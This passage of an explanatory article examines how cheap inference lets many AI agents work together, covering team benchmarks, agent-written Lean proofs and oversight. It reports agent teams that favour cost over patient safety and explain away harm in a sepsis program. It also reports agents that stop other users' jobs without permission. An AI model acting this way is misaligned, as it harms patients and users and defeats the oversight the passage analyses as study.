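because all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, the chance is 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. A user who can afford 10 attempts today could afford 1,000 after a 100-fold fall in price, and would go from usually failing to almost always succeeding.

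But the formula only gives the chance that at least one of the attempts is right. A user who picks one of the 100 answers at random is right only 1% of the time. Suppose a checking program accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts on average one right answer and about one wrong one, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. Taking the most common answer requires no checker, but it works only if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one.

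The attempts also have to be independent. A model could average a 1% success rate because it solves 2% of problems half the time and never solves the others. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve only that 2%, not 63%.

On the trend McFadyen and colleagues found for Humanity's Last Exam, one attempt with a tenth of the full token budget should answer roughly 36% of the questions. If ten such attempts were independent, together they would find a right answer to about 99%. The actual figure was 61%, because some questions were too hard for the model however often it tried.

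Copies can also hinder one another by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical agents chose where to send their jobs. In all 24 runs where one model's agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent made the same choice, which left capacity elsewhere unused. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private random number and sending those with low numbers to the other option.

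*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found something similar in a simulated traffic problem. After a shared warning, the AI drivers kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even though their journeys on the other road were long. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents being copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against one another. However, copies are also more likely to fail together.

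### Dividing the work, checking it and trading

Agents can instead each do a different part of a job. How much time this saves depends on the share of the work, *s*, that has to happen one step after another. With *n* agents, the job goes faster by at most a factor of

*1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)*

a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 10 agents finish about 5 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents about 10 times as fast. Beyond that point, making agents cheaper lowers the bill but hardly shortens the job, unless someone finds a better way to divide it.

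Cheap agents can also check one another's work. If a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 13% of the time. If a second agent reviews every step and catches 80% of the errors, the figure rises to 67%. The review might double the cost of inference, which is easier to accept when inference is cheap. But a reviewer that is a copy of the first agent may miss the same errors, so the gain could be much smaller.

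In a market, an agent could pay others to do the tasks it does badly. Agents could choose partners by price and reputation, so nobody would have to assign the work centrally. Tomašev and colleagues note that shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another already make this easier.

They also describe ways such a market could go wrong, some of which low costs make worse. An agent that can send a million offers for almost nothing may flood other agents with them, so they suggest a tiny tax on each transaction. Safety checks use compute, so a careful agent may lose customers to a careless one that charges less. To address this, they propose a safety certificate for which buyers would pay extra, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

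### When teams beat single agents on the same budget

A team of agents may do better than a single agent simply because it usually uses more computation. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, Anthropic described a research system in 2025 in which a lead agent directs several others in parallel, and this system beat a single agent by over 90% in internal tests. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the extra computation.

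Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this effect by giving teams and single agents the same total budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they debated, followed a coordinator, or did both.

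| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common business tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent's score. Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

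Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's official filings while others look at news and operations, and the coordinator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks can't be usefully divided this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up much of the budget.

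Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%, because there is less to gain and coordination takes as much effort as before. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical relationship behind it was not reliable under their stricter tests. Teams also didn't always help when a single agent scored below 45%, as the command-line tasks show. The poor results of the agents that worked separately are not evidence against repeated attempts, because nothing compared their answers or picked the best one.

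Coordination costs grew faster than the teams did. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the average number of turns a team of *n* agents needed:

*turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724*

It gives about 24 turns for 3 agents and 157 for 10, so each agent in the larger team takes about twice as many turns. One reason is that the number of pairs of agents that might need to communicate is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 45 for 10 agents and almost 500,000 for 1,000. In a separate test on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, each additional agent increased the others' token use.

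If these trends held for every kind of team, a thousand agents would spend nearly all their time coordinating. To avoid that, agents in larger teams have to communicate with each other much less.

### The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents translated a simplified version of it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code.

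The first attempts failed. The agents soon lost track of the project, stopped working together effectively and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. The platform keeps a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies, so an agent can pick one that hasn't been proved yet without asking dozens of other agents what they are doing. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

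The agents also checked one another's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before one tried to prove it, and they caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error that ruled out another's planned proof. On the fourth, an agent reviewed a lemma that another agent had expected to take days and found that it depended on a much harder theorem, which had been estimated to take months.

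People occasionally set priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. At Fable 5.2's list price, those tokens would cost $240,000, excluding input tokens. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to $24,000, which many more research groups could afford.

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in November a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents repeated the job in 30 hours, about 9 times as fast as the first team. If the first team's "dozens" of agents meant 50, the second team was 20 times as large, so its speed grew by less than half as much as its size. The extra agents account for only part of that speedup, because the newer model was also better and faster.

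The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

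Axiom then had its agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean. An Axiom employee quoted in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* says that the company imposed a partial hierarchy but that the agents found their own tasks and worked out what they could do in parallel.

### Why mathematics suits crowds

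If each of the 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. With Lean, a faulty proof fails the check and an agent tries again, so a low success rate per attempt only makes the project more expensive. Repeated attempts work well here because recognising a right answer costs almost nothing and needs no human judgement.

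Lean also reduces how much the agents need to communicate. Once Lean has verified a proof, any agent can use the theorem without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it, so a thousand agents can build on one another's results while knowing little about one another's work.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. An agent could prove a theorem that is true but useless because a definition is slightly wrong. This mattered less for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the final statement is short and a separate program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's main library.

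The agents also had a known proof to follow, so the result is better evidence that many agents together can carry out an enormous plan than that they can come up with one. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human effort to formalise the theorem, called the result an extraordinary achievement. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it.

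Some evidence suggests that teams can also find new results. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The agents could criticise one another's work over hours or days. Lean verified at least one of the solutions, a proof of Knuth's Cycles Conjecture.

After mathematics, software is the work a computer can check most easily. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days, with drivers, windows and a login screen. A program that starts and passes its tests can still have faults the tests don't cover, so a project like this needs more outside checking than a proof in Lean.

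### When nobody looks after the whole

Tests of separate parts may miss a fault in how the parts work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running the same model.

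Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to decide how much weight to give each. Teams gave less weight to safety. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two versions of Opus, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

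The teams' programs also treated fewer patients and so cost less. The gap therefore reflects a different choice between two goals and doesn't show that the teams were worse programmers. But their operators might not expect that choice from tests of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the difference between teams and single agents disappeared.

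Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

In a second experiment, on a system that recommends news articles, teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest gap here, at 3 points. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

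### When each agent has its own user

The agents in those experiments shared a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One coordinator | Team whose agents can talk | Team whose agents can't message each other |
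|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Full clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% | not included here |

In the computing scenarios, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four took any action, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission between 4 and 7 times per run. This usually raised the group's score, but the users who lost their jobs would probably object.

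Letting agents message each other didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could leave shared notes but not send messages succeeded more often than teams that could do both (81% against 70% on the runs they had in common). Missing information didn't cause most of the messaging teams' failures. Among the patients they failed whose facts had arrived in several calls, 80% had an agent who knew all the facts by the end, but no agent booked them in time.

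Clearer instructions raised the team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, though only the team got these instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. In the computing scenarios, every version of a team lead improved the score. A lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen.

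These failures are a warning about what could happen as cheap inference spreads through society and lets every person send an agent into the same booking systems and markets. Each agent may serve its user reasonably well while the users as a group end up worse off. A company with a thousand copies working on one goal wouldn't necessarily have the same problems.

### Whether quantity can replace quality

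Suppose one attempt by a strong model costs as much as 20 attempts by a cheap one, and the strong model solves 60% of a set of problems per attempt. If attempts are independent and a free program recognises right answers, the cheap model does as follows:

| Cheap model's chance per attempt | Chance with 20 attempts (same cost as one strong attempt) | Chance with 200 attempts (same money, inference 10 times cheaper) |
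|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 4.5% | 60% | 99.99% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The crowd beats a single attempt by the strong model if the cheap model succeeds more than 4.5% of the time. When both models become ten times cheaper, the strong model can also make ten attempts for the old price of one, and at least one would succeed 99.99% of the time. Price cuts shrink the gap between the models on problems that the cheap model sometimes solves, but a large gap remains on problems it never solves.

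VentureBeat's test with five planted bugs shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has a small chance of fixing a bug or no chance at all. By VentureBeat's figures, one attempt by Fable 5.2 cost as much as 89 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek fixed the simplest bug every time but succeeded only once in twelve attempts across the other four. If it had an 8% chance on each of those four, 89 attempts at each would almost certainly fix them all, but if it had no chance on three of them, more attempts would never fix those three. A buyer has to pay for many failures to find out which is true, and if the tests are poor, someone has to check every fix.

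Combining strong and cheap models is often a better use of money than relying on many cheap ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that when Fable 5 planned the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carried it out, the combination reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on a web research benchmark at 46% of the cost. When Sonnet 5 did software tasks and asked Fable 5 for advice about once per task, it reached 92% at 63% of the cost. These figures come from Anthropic and concern its own products.

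Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. On a similar web research benchmark, mixed teams with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 points below teams of only strong models. The two findings are compatible if Sonnet 5 is already good enough for most of the searching. The cheap models Kim and colleagues used, such as GPT-5 nano, were much weaker than Sonnet 5.

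Many AI systems together can replace a better model when the work splits into pieces that each system can sometimes do and that a computer can check. Large parts of software development and formal mathematics are like this. Planning a legal strategy or choosing a research question is much less suitable, because the parts depend on one another and people may disagree for years about whether the result is good. A single model that thinks for longer suits such work better because it keeps all its reasoning in one place.

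### Responsibility and oversight

A collective can cause harm without any single agent doing anything clearly wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". In the sepsis experiment, a programmer agent could complete its own part exactly as instructed while the finished program sent sick patients home. Punishing or retraining that agent would not fix the fault, which lay in how the operator had organised the team.

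One proposal would give every agent a permanent identity linked to a legal owner and record its actions in a tamper-proof log, so that investigators can trace harm back to a decision and a person. Agents that take on risky tasks could put down a deposit and lose it if they act negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading when activity rises suspiciously fast.

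Testing each model separately is not enough either, since the gap between single agents and teams varied so much from task to task. A network might also become generally capable without anyone releasing a new model, for example if someone introduces a better way to assign tasks to existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for clusters of agents that work together closely and persistently.

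A collective may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can see what its members send to one another but not what happens inside one model. This is plausible for a company's own agents or a regulated marketplace, but much less plausible for agents that people run on their own machines, which need never join such a market. Even where the messages are visible, they are useful only if someone can keep up with them.

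Cheap inference makes it harder for people to review what AI agents do. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute, they take 1.44 million a day. A person who needs a minute to review each action can review 480 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing every action would take 3,000 people, or 30,000 people if there were 10,000 agents. Other AI systems could do much of the reviewing, but they may miss the same mistakes the agents do.

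Overseers can also check a random sample of actions. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If overseers review 1% of actions and always recognise a violation, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 violations. But if the collective can do serious damage with one action, overseers have only a 1% chance of catching it. High-stakes actions, such as large payments or changes to a power grid, therefore need approval before they happen.
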